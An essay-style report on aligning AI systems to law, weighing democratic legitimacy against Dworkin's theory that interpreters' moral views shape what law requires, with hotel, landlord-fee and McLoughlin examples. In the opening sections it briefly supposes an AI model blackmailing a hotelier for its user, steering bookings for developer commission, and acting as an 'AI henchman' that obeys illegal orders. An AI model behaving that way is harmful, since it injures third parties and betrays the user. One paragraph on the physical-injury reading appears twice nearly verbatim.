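# Whose moral views guide an AI's reading of the law: interpretation and democratic legitimacy

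## The democratic argument for aligning AI to law

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to act as they ought to. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) divides the problem into a normative half, deciding how a system ought to act, and a technical half, building a system that acts that way. The normative half requires choosing an alignment target, which is whatever the designers want the system to serve or obey. The target might be the user's wishes, a list of principles the developer has written, or the law.

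Legal alignment is the project of designing AI systems to act in accordance with legal rules, principles and methods. One of the main reasons for it is democratic legitimacy, since people in a democracy elect the legislators who make the law but not the employees who write an AI company's principles. But following a law requires interpreting it, and on one influential theory of interpretation, the interpreter's own moral views help determine what the law requires. If an AI system reads the law that way, it may act on some values that no legislature has approved.

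### Choosing what an AI system obeys

*Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* (Boeglin 2026) uses a hotel booking to show why it matters what an AI is aligned to. A user asks ChatGPT to reserve the best hotel room in Speedway, Indiana, for a night in late May 2027. The Indianapolis 500 takes place there that day, and the top-rated hotel with a vacancy wants $1,000. An equally good hotel in neighboring Indianapolis is far cheaper. An assistant that serves the user's wishes has to work out whether the user is going to the race. One that served its developer might pick whichever room earned OpenAI the higher commission. One that served only the user's wishes might blackmail the hotelier into lowering the price, provided the user didn't mind. An assistant that followed the law would not choose a room for OpenAI's benefit, because the law on agents requires loyalty to the person they act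 for, and it would not blackmail the hotelier, because blackmail is a crime.

At present, developers mostly write the specifications they align AI to themselves. During training, people or other AI models rate the system's outputs against these specifications, so that the system gradually produces more outputs that meet them. OpenAI calls its document a Model Spec. Anthropic calls the document for its model, Claude, a constitution. The original 2023 version drew some of its principles from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and others from Apple's terms of service, which suggests how free the company was to choose. Kolt and colleagues object that such choices are often opaque and get little public input or scrutiny. Only a few projects have gathered principles from members of the public.

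The same survey divides legal alignment into three research pathways. The first uses the content of law as the target. A system would follow the rules for human beings whether or not they actually apply to it, so it would make no fraudulent statements when marketing a product and would respect copyright when building a website. The second applies lawyers' methods of interpretation to instructions that are not law. Suppose a system has a standing instruction to "respect privacy", and a user asks it to work out from public information who is behind some anonymous social media accounts. The system could compare earlier cases and consider the instruction's purpose, much as a judge would with a statute. The third uses legal concepts and institutions as a blueprint, for instance by giving an AI assistant something like a trustee's duty of loyalty to a beneficiary.

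The democratic argument is about the first of these. A company's privacy instruction doesn't gain a legislature's authority just because the system reads it the way a lawyer would.

Legal alignment also differs from regulating AI companies. A regulator tells a company what to do and fines it for disobeying, while legal alignment concerns how the AI system itself behaves. The two can work together. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the law require AI agents to refuse to break the law for the people they serve, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. The paper defines an AI agent as a system that does computer-based tasks as well as a human expert. It warns of "AI henchmen", agents loyal enough to carry out any order, legal or not. A government staffed by such agents would lack a check that human officials now provide when they refuse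 to break the law.

The field is young but growing. More than forty scholars attended a workshop on law-following AI in August 2025, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026). Some of them see a stronger connection between law and alignment than others do. Caputo's *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) treats the two as having the same structure, so a solution in one may carry over to the other. If so, the problems may carry over too, including an old problem in legal theory, which is how much judges' own views shape their rulings.

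### A right rule and a rule with the right to govern

Democratic legitimacy is a rule's right to govern people because it came from a procedure in which they share as equals. It does not depend on whether the rule is good.

If an economist correctly worked out the ideal rate of inheritance tax, and the legislature debated the matter and passed a worse rate, people would owe the worse rate. The economist could publish, campaign or run for office, but couldn't send out tax bills. Being right about a rule doesn't give anyone the authority to impose it on people who disagree, and a legislature can have that authority even when it is wrong. Boeglin quotes the legal ethicists Alice Woolley and W. Bradley Wendel, who hold that law's moral claim comes from its status as law in a democratic state rather than from the virtue of its content.

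An AI company is in roughly the economist's position. Its staff may have thought harder than any legislator about what an assistant should tell a terminally ill user who asks about assisted dying, and they may even have the best answer. But the company would be applying its staff's own answer in conversations with a very large number of people who had no say in it.

Spelled out, the argument for law goes like this:

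1. People disagree about values, and there is no prospect that they will stop.
2. Democratic lawmaking settles such disagreements fairly, through a procedure in which people share as equals.
3. A company that picks values for its AI system has no comparable procedure behind its choice.
4. An AI system that follows the law acts on what democratic lawmaking has settled.
5. So the law has a better claim to guide an AI system than values that a company picks.

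The argument's conclusion is only comparative. It doesn't make the law a complete guide to conduct, and hardly anybody in this literature thinks it is one. The law leaves people free to be unkind in many ways, so Kolt and colleagues describe legal alignment as a lower bound, necessary but not sufficient for safe and ethical AI. Above that bound, an AI still needs other values, which may well come from the company. The argument does rule out substituting a company's values for the law where there is law.

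### Three versions

Nay (2022), in *Law Informs Code*, starts from the problem that nobody can specify in advance how desirable every action would be in every situation, so an AI is trained on a small sample of situations and has to generalize from it. Legislators have the same problem, since they can't foresee all the circumstances in which officials will apply their bills. Over a long time, legislators and courts have developed ways of turning vague goals into directives that other people can use in new cases. Nay therefore proposes aligning AI to democratically endorsed law, and treats public law (which deals with society at large rather than private bargains) as an up-to-date store of the values a society has endorsed.

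Nay then compares law with other sources of values that researchers have suggested, such as surveys, collections of situations that people have labeled as ethical or unethical, and the beliefs of developers. Of these, only law has an authoritative way of combining many people's preferences. Courts can also settle disputes about what the law means, and legal experts can advise until they do. Nay grants that law partly reflects who has held political power and does not perfectly reflect what citizens want. Basing AI systems' values on law would have the further benefit of making political participation count for more, since citizens who got the law changed would also change how the systems behave.

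The democratic argument mixes two claims about law. One is that law is good evidence of what people value, and the other is that law has the authority to decide between them when their values conflict. A large, careful survey could be better evidence than a statute that no legislature has looked at for forty years, but it has no authority to decide anything. Nay's talk of a knowledge base suggests the claim about evidence, while the complaint that surveys lack an authoritative method suggests the claim about authority. The numbered argument needs the claim about authority. Otherwise a company with good enough polling could claim to know the public's values better than Congress does, and premise 3 would give no reason to prefer the law.

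Kolt and colleagues argue that people who can't agree on whether an act is moral can often still find out whether it is lawful, because there are formal procedures for that. Members of the public can write to legislators, comment on proposed agency rules, and serve on juries. Courts and agencies often have to give reasons for their decisions, so others can check them. Little of this exists inside an AI company, where even the models that score a system's answers during training are often secret. When a legislature amends a statute, the target of legal alignment changes too, though engineers still have to get the change into the system. Kolt and colleagues qualify their claims about law heavily ("ideally", "at least in principle", "when operating properly"), so they are comparing law at its best with company practice as it stands. The gap between actual legislatures and actual companies is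 presumably smaller, but still large.

Legitimacy is the last of Boeglin's four arguments for legal alignment. The others are that developers want to avoid liability anyway, that centuries of use have made law workable, and that statutes and case reports give an AI system plenty to learn from. Boeglin holds that law has a stronger claim to legitimacy than any competing set of rules for governing behavior, at least in democratic countries. People with opposed ethical commitments fight in the legislature over which values will bind everyone, and the resulting law stays more or less current as society changes. Because law differs from place to place, developers could also adjust a system to each jurisdiction instead of imposing one set of values worldwide.

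Boeglin adds that the claim to legitimacy is strongest for statutes and applies only "to a certain extent" to the common law, which judges have built up case by case, and to the regulations that agencies write. This makes sense because voters can remove a legislator who backs a bad statute, but they have less direct control over agency officials and in many places can't remove a judge at all.

The ranking is awkward for legal alignment, though, because much of the law that an AI assistant would need from day to day ranks low. In the hotel example, a statute may well cover the blackmail, but in the United States the duty of loyalty that keeps the assistant from chasing commissions comes largely from judges, as does much of the law of negligence and contract. So premise 2 fully covers only part of the law, even before any question of interpretation arises. For the rest, a defender has to rely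 on something weaker, for instance that a legislature could have overturned the judges' rule but has not.

### Is the law itself legitimate?

The most familiar objection to premise 2 is that real legislatures don't represent people equally. Boeglin mentions gerrymandered seats in Congress, presidents who lost the national vote and an unelected Supreme Court, and also discusses the older criticism that law entrenches existing inequalities of power and wealth. One reply is that if the law is flawed, people should reform it for everyone, and it's unclear why its flaws are a reason for AI systems to follow different rules from the rest of us. Another is that some set of norms has to guide the systems, and the alternatives do worse. Boeglin's example is an AI system that follows the tenets of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. No electorate has adopted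 those tenets, however good they are.

The second part seems right but limited. An argument that only compares law with company values can hold even if Congress has serious democratic flaws, as long as companies have worse ones. The argument is weaker when law is compared with a democratic alternative, such as a large, representative citizens' assembly that writes principles for AI systems. Such an assembly might represent the public better than a gerrymandered legislature. It would lack the legislature's recognized authority to bind people, but a legislature could grant it some.

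The first part is weaker, because the same rules can work differently when AI systems follow them. Kolt and colleagues point out that lawmakers wrote most laws expecting only partial enforcement, and that people sometimes break a law for good reasons, such as getting someone to a hospital quickly or protesting through civil disobedience. An AI system that always obeyed the law would remove that leeway. It could also magnify any bias already in the law. Their hardest case is a tax law that mainly harms a minority. Telling that minority to reform the law for everyone doesn't help much, because it has too little political power to get the law repealed.

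In undemocratic states, premise 2 is false, so the argument gives no support to following the law. All three versions are in effect limited to democracies. Boeglin worries that a system tuned to local law might adopt a country's racial or religious discrimination. Kolt and colleagues hold that a robustly aligned system must not comply with laws that support genocide or slavery. They suggest international human rights law as one possible standard where domestic law falls short, but warn that a system that picks which laws to follow could weaken the rule of law. These answers may well be correct, but a developer who exempts a system from some countries' laws or some statutes is relying on their own moral judgment, which the argument was supposed to avoid.

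Children and resident foreigners live under laws they can't vote on, and AI makes this problem larger because the systems work across borders. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, objects that laws can embody the biases of dominant groups and fail to account for the transnational settings in which AI operates. Someone has to choose which country's law a system follows. Kolt and colleagues list several options, including the law of the place where the system operates, where its servers are, where its developer or user is based, and where the people its actions affect are located. If a system screening job applicants in Nairobi follows the law of California, where its developer is based, the applicants had no more part in making that law than in writing the company's principles. Following Kenyan law would be better in this respect, and Boeglin's suggestion of adjusting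 systems to each jurisdiction would support this, but when an action affects people in five countries, no single electorate includes them all.

Boeglin's comparative reply still helps a little here, since foreigners have no vote at the company either. Together, these objections narrow the argument more than they defeat it. The argument works best for statutes, in reasonably functioning democracies, when most of the people the system affects can vote.

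### What the legislature settled

The remaining premise, premise 4, is that an AI system that follows the law acts on what democratic lawmaking has settled. This can sound too obvious to need a defense, and for a speed limit of 60 miles an hour it more or less is.

But suppose a legislature bans landlords from charging tenants "unfair" fees and leaves the word undefined. A landlord tells the AI agent that manages his apartments to charge a $200 fee to every tenant who renews a lease. Renewal costs the landlord almost nothing, and the lease mentions the fee on page 14. The agent is meant to follow the law, and it must either send the bills or refuse.

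If an unfair fee is one that the landlord concealed, the bills are probably lawful. If it is one far above the cost of the service, they aren't. If it is one that takes advantage of tenants who have nowhere else to go, the answer depends on the local housing market. All of these are ordinary uses of the word, so looking it up in a dictionary won't settle which one applies. The legislators may have chosen "unfair" because they couldn't agree on anything more exact. Their vote settled some cases, such as an invented charge that a landlord adds without warning after tenants have moved in, but not this one. To decide about the renewal fee, the agent needs a view of what landlords owe tenants, and according to premise 1 people disagree about that sort of thing.

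An agent can't avoid the difficulty by waiting for a court, as Nay's account might suggest, because it has to act before any court has ruled, and the first judge to get the case will have to interpret the same word. Kolt and colleagues say designers must choose a method of interpretation, with options that include focusing on the statute's text or on its purpose, but they deliberately take no side. Boeglin concedes that legal reasoning has to draw on norms from outside the law. Hernandez Delgado goes further, arguing that an AI system that follows only the letter of the law will find loopholes, while one that follows its spirit has to infer the moral purpose behind the rules, so legal alignment "collapses back into value alignment". That conclusion is probably too strong, because an agent that asks what a statute was meant to stop has much less discretion than one that asks what would be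 best all things considered.

The size of this difference depends on the theory of interpretation. The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that judges should read the law as one coherent set of principles and choose the morally best of the readings that fit past law, a theory he called law as integrity. For an AI system that reads statutes this way, premise 4 is true only if the moral judgment used to choose the reading is somehow part of what the legislature settled.

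## How fit and justification work, and where the interpreter's moral views enter

Dworkin developed his theory in opposition to H.L.A. Hart, an English legal philosopher and the best-known modern defender of legal positivism. Positivists hold that what the law is depends on social facts, such as what a legislature enacted, and not on what would be morally good. According to Hart, a rule written in ordinary language has a core of clear cases and a fringe of doubtful ones. A ban on vehicles in a park clearly covers a car, but perhaps not a child's electric scooter. In doubtful cases the judge has to use judicial discretion, making what Hart called "a fresh choice between open alternatives" (quoted in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*). Hart thought this discretion unavoidable and even useful, since lawmakers can't foresee every situation and often haven't decided what they would want in the ones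 they miss.

Dworkin thought judges have much less discretion than this. A legal system contains principles as well as explicit rules, and the principles can settle a hard case, meaning one that the existing legal materials do not clearly settle. Christie (1987) recounts in *Dworkin's "Empire"* that Dworkin came to hold that a hard case with no right answer would be "extremely rare", if there are any.

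Hart and Dworkin both expect a judge's moral views to matter in hard cases, but they disagree about whether the judge is adding to the law or interpreting it. Suppose a court has to decide whether the landlord's $200 renewal fee is "unfair". Hart would say that the statute doesn't settle the question and the judge is adding to it, while Dworkin would say that the judge is working out what the statute already required. This matters for the democratic argument because an interpreter who adds to the law isn't acting on what the legislature settled, unless the legislature meant to delegate the choice. Premise 4 is therefore more likely to hold in hard cases if Dworkin is right that the law already contains an answer.

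### Reading the law as a single work

Dworkin gives his fullest account of law as integrity in *Law's Empire* (1986). He argues that a judge should treat the law, as far as possible, as though one author had written all of it to express a coherent view of justice and fairness. No such author exists, and Christie expects many people to find the assumption absurd.

What Dworkin called checkerboard statutes show why he wanted the law to be coherent. *Dworkin and Legal Pragmatism* (Westmoreland, 1991) discusses a country that is evenly divided over abortion and compromises by banning it only for women born in odd-numbered years. Each side gets half of what it wants, yet hardly anyone would accept such a law. According to Dworkin, this is because the state would need a principle to justify one half of the law and would have to reject the same principle to justify the other. Westmoreland doubts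 that a separate value of integrity is needed to explain the objection, since justice alone seems enough to condemn the compromise.

*Natural Law Revisited* (Dworkin, 1982) compares judges to novelists who write a book together, one chapter each. Every novelist after the first has to read the earlier chapters, decide what the story is about, and continue it so that the whole becomes the best novel it can be. Suppose the earlier chapters are the opening of *A Christmas Carol*. The next writer might read Scrooge as born wicked, or as a good man corrupted by a greedy society. If the chapters about Scrooge's youth rule out the first reading, the writer has to use the second. If they fit both, the writer will choose the one that makes the better book, and that choice will probably be influenced by whether the writer believes people like Scrooge are born bad.

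In a harder version of the chain novel, the writer may think the wicked Scrooge is truer to human nature, although a few incidents in the earlier chapters don't fit him and would have to count as mistakes. Dworkin has no formula for this. The writer must decide whether a more truthful book with some mistakes in its plot is better than a tidier but shallower one.

Judges face the same two demands, but they judge the result by political morality instead of literary merit. Fit requires an interpretation to account for enough of the existing statutes and decisions. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Dworkin, selections from Law's Empire*, a philosophy course handout, treats fit as partly a question of how many past decisions the interpretation would class as mistakes. Justification requires the judge to choose the morally best of the interpretations that fit.

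Dworkin invented Hercules, a judge of unlimited skill and patience, to show what the complete method would involve. Hercules can justify an entire legal system at once. Real judges can justify only the part that seems relevant to the case, but they should be ready to look further if doing so might change their conclusion.

### Six readings of the emotional injury cases

In *Law's Empire*, Dworkin gives Hercules a real case, *McLoughlin v O'Brian*. A road accident in England killed one of Mrs McLoughlin's children and injured her husband and several of her other children. She wasn't there, but about an hour and a half later she saw the survivors in the hospital, her daughter still covered in dirt and oil, and she sued for the emotional harm this did to her. Earlier courts had compensated people for emotional injury suffered at the scene of an accident, but no court had ruled on injury suffered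 later and somewhere else. The MIT handout also lists practical worries that more claims might congest the courts, raise the price of liability insurance and encourage fraud. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled for her in 1982.

Hercules starts with six candidate interpretations of the earlier cases. In slightly simplified form, they are:

1. Only physical injury gives anyone a right to compensation.
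2. People have a right to compensation for emotional injury at the scene of an accident, but not for emotional injury they suffer later.
3. People should receive compensation for emotional injury when a practice of paying it would lower the total cost of accidents or otherwise make the community richer.
4. People have a right to compensation for any injury that directly results from carelessness, however hard it was to foresee.
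5. People have a right to compensation for an injury that results from carelessness, but only if the careless person could reasonably have foreseen it.
6. People have a right to compensation for foreseeable injury, except where paying it would put a ruinous burden on the careless person, out of proportion to the fault.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* points out that Hercules draws up this list of possible readings before he reads the precedents. An interpreter can't choose a reading that never came to mind, and which ones come to mind presumably depends in part on what the interpreter already finds plausible as a matter of justice. Dworkin pays little attention to this, perhaps because he imagines Hercules as a judge who would think of every possible reading.

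The interpreter next checks the candidate readings against the precedents. Rejecting the physical-injury reading requires hardly any moral judgment. Courts had awarded compensation for emotional injury, and no judge who believed that only physical injury counts could have made those awards.

A candidate interpretation also has to state a principle of justice. The at-the-scene reading fits the emotional injury cases perfectly, since every successful claimant had been at or near the scene and no court had awarded damages for an injury suffered away from it. Hercules still rejects it because it gives no moral reason for drawing the line there. A mother's grief at a hospital doesn't seem to deserve less than the same grief at the roadside. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* notes that this requirement separates fit in law from statistical fit in machine learning, where a rule that matched all the data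 would be hard to outperform.

This is also the first step where the interpreter's moral convictions can decide the outcome. A judge might think that careless drivers are entitled to a clear limit on what they owe, and that the scene of the accident is a reasonable place to put it. That judge would see a principle, though a rough one, in the at-the-scene reading. Hercules needs a view about which reasons for limiting liability are good to reject that reading as arbitrary.

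The economic reading raises the same difficulty. Dworkin distinguishes principles, which give people rights, from policies, which serve a goal of the community as a whole. If the economic reading means only that the community would benefit from cheaper accidents, it describes a policy and can't show that Mrs McLoughlin has a right to compensation. It could also mean that everyone has a right to whatever rule would make the community richer. That has the form of a principle, but Dworkin rejects it later in the book because, Christie reports, he thinks people have no moral duty to maximize wealth. Many economists who study law would dispute that moral claim.

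The physical-injury reading fails the next step, the test against precedent, and rejecting it there takes hardly any moral judgment. Courts had awarded compensation for emotional injury, and no judge who believed that only physical injury counts could have made those awards.

Hercules then extends the test from emotional injury cases to the rest of the law. Suppose courts have compensated people for physical injuries on the road only when the driver could have foreseen the injury. That would count against the direct-cause reading, because it would protect emotional injuries more than physical ones, and it's hard to think of a principle that justifies doing so. A judge who looked only at the emotional injury cases would have no reason to reject that reading.

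That leaves the last two readings, both of which make foreseeability the test. They differ when a moment's carelessness causes foreseeable losses so large that paying for them would ruin the person at fault. If the wider law fits both readings well enough, Hercules has to choose the morally better one. Someone who thinks the injured should never bear a loss that another person carelessly caused will prefer full liability, while someone who thinks a penalty should be in proportion to the fault will prefer an exception for these ruinous losses.

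### How much fit is enough

In this simplified example, each candidate either passes or fails the test of fit. Real precedents conflict, so a judge has to decide how much fit to require.

Dworkin describes fit as a rough threshold that any acceptable reading has to reach. His article on natural law lists several questions a judge has to answer to set it. How many decisions can a reading write off as mistakes? Do recent decisions count for more than old ones? Does a reading have to match the opinions that judges wrote, or only the results they reached? How much weight should it give to what the public believed at the time? Someone who requires support in the written opinions may have to reject an economic reading of the accident cases, because the earlier judges never mentioned economics. Someone who looks only at results could accept it, so two people with the same politics could still disagree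 about the law.

Interpreters must also decide what belongs in the legal record, a point Levenbook (1986) presses in *The Sustained Dworkin*. American judges often consult what legislative committees said about a statute's purpose, but they disagree about why this should matter and whether it bears on what the law is. A judge who counts these statements as part of the record has more material to fit than one who ignores them. Dworkin accepts that identifying the material takes some interpretation. Levenbook objects that his theory then has no independent way to determine where interpretation of the law should start. Lawyers agree about most of the material in practice, so the objection probably matters less for everyday cases than for the philosophy of law. Still, it means that interpreters must use their own judgment before they can test any reading of the law for fit.

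A judge may answer these questions unconsciously. Dworkin writes that "any judge's working approach would include some tacit conception of what 'fit' is". In *Law's Empire*, he grants that each judge develops a working conception of law through training and experience and relies on it, perhaps without thinking about it. He also calls law as integrity "an approach, in questions rather than answers" (quoted in *Le droit comme intégrité*, 2015). He expects other judges who accept the approach to answer some of the questions differently from Hercules.

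Dworkin treats fit as part of the same overall judgment as justification, not as a technical matter separate from morality. He imagines a place where courts have always refused to let clients sue their lawyers for negligence, although patients can sue doctors. A new judge thinks the rule is unjust. Others defend it on the principle that lawyers owe their first duty to the courts, which the judge finds unconvincing. If the judge accepts that the law contains this principle, the law is coherent but includes something wrong. If the judge leaves the principle out, a whole line of decisions was mistaken, and the lawyer who loses today is treated worse than every lawyer before. The judge has to decide which flaw is worse. Dworkin says it would be absurd to suppose that all the lawyers and judges in a community share convictions that could settle this.

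### Justice, fairness and the final ranking

Hercules considers both justice and fairness when he ranks the readings that fit. Justice is about which outcome is right, which he judges by his own view. Fairness, as Dworkin uses the word, is about sharing political power properly, so it gives Hercules a reason to respect what people in the community believe. If he thinks full liability is more just, but most people think a careless driver shouldn't face ruin, then justice favors the reading that imposes full liability and fairness favors the one that limits it.

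When justice and fairness conflict, Hercules has no external standard for deciding which should win. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, he has to rely on his own higher-level sense of how the two interact, and the balance may differ from one area of law to another. The essay finds it unclear whether a court system staffed entirely by Herculeses would apply the law consistently. This seems right, because even highly skilled judges with unlimited time and perfect memories could disagree if one gave more weight to public opinion than another.

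Fairness limits how idiosyncratic a ruling can be. The theory gives a judge with very unusual views about drivers a reason not to impose them on everyone, but the judge also decides how strong that reason is.

Sometimes judges disagree about what the law is only because they have different ideas of justice. Dworkin imagines two judges considering the case of a pedestrian hit by a speeding driver on a road where most drivers speed. One believes that pedestrians have no business walking there and should look out for themselves. The other believes that pedestrians may assume drivers will obey the law, even when there is good evidence that they won't. Dworkin says it would strain language to call this a disagreement about fit, because the judges differ only in their moral views. He adds that neither could prove the other wrong, though he still thinks one of them may be right. But if nobody can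 prove which answer is right, the answer the parties get depends on the convictions of the judge who hears their case.

### A worked example

An example with numbers invented for this report, not taken from Dworkin, shows how these choices interact. Suppose that courts have now decided ten cases under the statute, none of them about renewal fees, and that a landlord again charges the $200 renewal fee. We'll assume that the landlord didn't conceal the fee, because the lease mentioned it. The town has plenty of empty apartments, so tenants who dislike the fee can move.

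| A fee is unfair if it... | Past decisions this explains | Is the renewal fee unfair? |
|---|---|---|
| was concealed by the landlord | 9 of 10 | No |
| is far above the cost of the service | 8 of 10 | Yes |
| exploits tenants who have nowhere else to go | 5 of 10 | No |

Two interpreters, Ana and Ben, both require a reading to explain at least seven of the ten decisions, which eliminates the exploitation reading. Ana thinks people should keep to terms they had a chance to read, so she prefers the concealment reading and would allow the fee. Ben thinks it is wrong to charge people $200 for nearly nothing, whatever the lease says, so he prefers the overcharging reading and would forbid it. They agree about every precedent and about the threshold, and they reach different results only because they rank the two remaining readings differently. The concealment reading explains one more decision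 than the overcharging reading, but this doesn't count in its favor, because Ana and Ben stop comparing fit once both readings have passed the threshold.

Suppose instead that Ana and Ben agree about morality. Both rank the exploitation reading first, the overcharging reading second and the concealment reading last. Ana still requires seven decisions, but Ben requires only five. Ana therefore has to use the overcharging reading, so she finds the fee unfair. Ben can use the exploitation reading, and he finds the fee lawful because the tenants have other places to go. If apartments in the town were scarce, the fee would fail under both readings, and the tenants would not notice that Ana and Ben disagreed.

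If Ana and Ben both required nine decisions, fit alone would settle the case. Only the concealment reading would remain, and the fee would be lawful even if they both thought that reading morally mistaken. The choice of reading also stops mattering when every reading leads to the same result. Suppose a landlord invents a charge and adds it without warning after tenants have moved in. The charge was concealed, pays for no service, and exploits people already committed to a lease, so Ana and Ben would both forbid it under any of these thresholds and rankings.

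Dworkin offers the fixed threshold only as a rule of thumb. He would accept a weaker fit from a reading that is far better morally. Suppose Ben gives the three readings 2, 5 and 9 points out of 10 for moral merit, in the order of the table, and adds them to the number of decisions each explains. The totals are 11, 13 and 14, so the exploitation reading wins although it fails to explain half the cases. If he counts fit double, the totals are 20, 21 and 19, and the overcharging reading wins. If he counts fit four times, they are 38, 37 and 29, and the concealment reading wins. The result changes with the weight he gives to fit, even though the precedents and his moral views stay the same. Dworkin would surely have found this arithmetic too mechanical, but a judge who trades fit against moral merit has to decide how much each counts, because the theory doesn't specify it.

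### Does fit constrain anyone?

Many critics think that a test this flexible can't do much to constrain an interpreter. Westmoreland asks whether Dworkin makes legal history "so protean" that fit becomes meaningless. He focuses mainly on constitutional rights cases, where Hercules doesn't have to follow what the framers intended, even when their intentions are clear, and gives more weight to what past judges did than to what they said. That leaves largely abstract wording and a list of results, which many different principles could explain. Westmoreland concludes that no institutional constraint stops Hercules from pursuing justice as he sees it.

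Westmoreland's argument is most convincing for the broad phrases he applies it to, such as "equal protection". It is less convincing for a detailed tax code with thousands of rulings behind it, where most readings an interpreter might favor will conflict with some provision or ruling. Westmoreland himself accepts that some readings fail, such as one that treats American law as mainly a scheme for promoting beauty.

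Legal Planet's *Dworkin Does Dallas* (2013) makes a similar complaint about the chain novel, using the television series *Dallas* to argue that continuing someone else's story constrains a writer very little. The show's writers killed off a main character, then brought him back a season later by revealing that another character had dreamed everything since his death. Nothing in the earlier episodes ruled this out. Judges can't erase a year of decisions this way, but they can call earlier decisions mistakes or find a new principle that changes what those decisions stood for. Dworkin welcomes the second approach, and praises the American judge Benjamin Cardozo for reinterpreting a variety of earlier cases to find in them the principle behind the modern law of negligence.

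Another worry is that justification could override even a clear rule. Solum (2010), in *The Unity of Interpretation*, traces a change in Dworkin's method. In his 1975 article "Hard Cases", Dworkin seemed to propose that judges first find the rules that fit the legal record, and turn to justification only if those rules would decide the case differently. On Solum's reading, the later *Law's Empire* merges these two steps into one. The judge builds the moral theory that best justifies the whole record and takes the content of the law from that theory, in easy cases as well as hard ones. The result will usually be the same, since a theory that couldn't make sense of a speed limit would be a poor justification of traffic law. But if the best theory did conflict with the clear meaning of a statute, the judge would follow the theory.

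Dworkin answers that an interpreter's convictions about fit can constrain the same interpreter's convictions about justice. He imagines a judge who strongly believes in consumers' rights, in a place where courts have sided with the manufacturers of defective products in a long, unbroken line of cases. The judge can't honestly find a principle of strong consumers' rights in those cases. Reading them that way would make the courts' history look cynical or incoherent rather than show it in its best light. Similarly, nobody can read an Agatha Christie mystery as a philosophical novel about death, however much they prefer philosophical novels, because that reading would make too much of the book accidental. So the judge has to rule for the manufacturer. Dworkin doesn't regard this as a defeat for the judge's convictions, since one of them is that the law should treat people according to consistent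 principles.

Solum points out that any real legal system contains moral mistakes, so the theory that best justifies it will differ from the theory Hercules would think best if he could start afresh. This supports Dworkin, because the two theories would be the same if fit didn't constrain the choice. Some of Dworkin's critics even object that the constraint is too strong, and that in hard cases a judge should act directly on the best moral theory.

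So fit can constrain at least a judge who has a settled view of how much fit to require and sticks to it when the result is unwelcome. It does much less to constrain one who adjusts the standard to suit the case. Dworkin admits that his method leaves "much room for deception, including self-deception", though he thinks judges can mostly tell when they, or their colleagues, have followed it honestly. Other people can also check to some extent, by looking at many of a judge's decisions together. A judge who demands nine precedents out of ten for readings he dislikes, and accepts five for readings he likes, will eventually leave a visible pattern. But no such check can make different interpreters agree. Ana could always require seven precedents and Ben five, both in good faith, and they could keep reaching opposite results under the same statute for their whole careers.

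## The democratic objection to judges who interpret by their moral views

Suppose Ben is a judge who rules that the renewal fee is unfair because nobody should have to pay $200 for nearly nothing. He has given the statute a moral reading, an interpretation that rests partly on a judgment of what is morally best. Ana would have ruled for the landlord. The landlord might complain that Ben imposed his personal values instead of applying the law, or that Ben is no better at moral reasoning than the legislators who wrote the statute. The landlord might also complain that Ben has no right to settle a moral disagreement for everyone else, however well he reasons.

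These complaints call for different answers, though critics of judges often treat them as one. Ben could partly answer the complaint about personal values by showing that he followed the precedents honestly, and he could answer the complaint about competence with an excellent record on moral questions. Neither would answer the complaint about authority, because Ben, like the economist with the ideal inheritance tax, could be right and still lack the authority to decide.

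Jeremy Waldron, a legal and political philosopher who studied under Dworkin, has developed the complaint about authority in most detail. His main target is judicial review, the power of courts to set aside or refuse to apply legislation, usually because it violates rights. A judge who interprets the word "unfair" does something less drastic, so applying Waldron's argument to Ben takes extra steps.

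### Judges' personal values

Robert Bork, an American law professor and later a federal judge, objected to judges relying on their personal values in a 1971 article, "Neutral Principles and Some First Amendment Problems". He compared a married couple who want to use contraceptives despite a state ban with an electric company that wants to emit more smoke than the law allows. In Bork's reading, the Constitution ranks neither wish above the majority's wish to forbid the conduct. A judge who ranks them anyway can rely only on personal values, so Bork thought that in a democracy the legislature should make the choice.

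Antonin Scalia, a Supreme Court justice, was more concerned with how the public would react to such rulings. *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (Waldron 2006) quotes his dissent in *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, a 1992 abortion case. The Court had relied on what it called "reasoned judgment", which Scalia described as "philosophical predilection and moral intuition". He said people mostly left the Court alone while they thought the justices were doing lawyers' work on texts and traditions. But if the justices are making value judgments, he argued, the people's are at least as good, and the people are right to protest.

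Scalia's remedy was to read the Constitution as people understood it when they ratified it. The New Republic's *Virtues and Verdicts* attributes this view to Scalia and his colleague Clarence Thomas, and counts them among the critics who want to remove moral judgment from rulings. The remedy works best where the original meaning settles the question, but some legal texts require judges to make a moral judgment. *Judges as moral reasoners* (Waldron, 2009) mentions the Eighth Amendment, which forbids excessive bail and cruel punishments. "Unfair" is a word like "excessive" or "cruel", and its original meaning probably wouldn't settle whether the renewal fee is unfair any more than a dictionary would.

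The complaint that judges impose their personal values is strongest when a judge disregards a clear text, and weaker when the text raises a moral question. Law as integrity also partly answers this complaint, because it sometimes requires judges to rule against their own convictions, as Dworkin's pro-consumer judge had to.

### Disagreement and equal participation

Waldron's argument starts from disagreement. His book *Law and Disagreement* (1999) describes the "circumstances of politics", which Latham-Gambi's *Jeremy Waldron and the Circumstances of Politics* explains as the felt need for a common decision despite disagreement. A society needs some rule about abortion even when its members disagree, but it can leave disagreements about the meaning of *Hamlet* unsettled.

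Waldron is concerned with disagreements that better information or better motives wouldn't resolve. In *Jeremy Waldron on Law and Disagreement*, Estlund stresses that when Waldron says people disagree reasonably, he is making a partly moral claim, not just reporting that they disagree. The idea comes from the American philosopher John Rawls, who argued that careful people will reach different conclusions about religion and the good life because the questions are hard and people's experiences differ. Waldron extends this to justice and rights. For example, two people who both care deeply about free speech can disagree about banning racist hate speech.

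If neither side can dismiss the other as ignorant or selfish, they need a fair way to decide. Waldron thinks everyone should take part as an equal. In *The Constitutional Conception of Democracy*, he calls participation in lawmaking "the right of rights" and connects it with what it means to have rights at all. Treating people as having rights means trusting them to think responsibly about how their interests relate to other people's. It would be odd to trust them that far and then let somebody else decide what their rights are.

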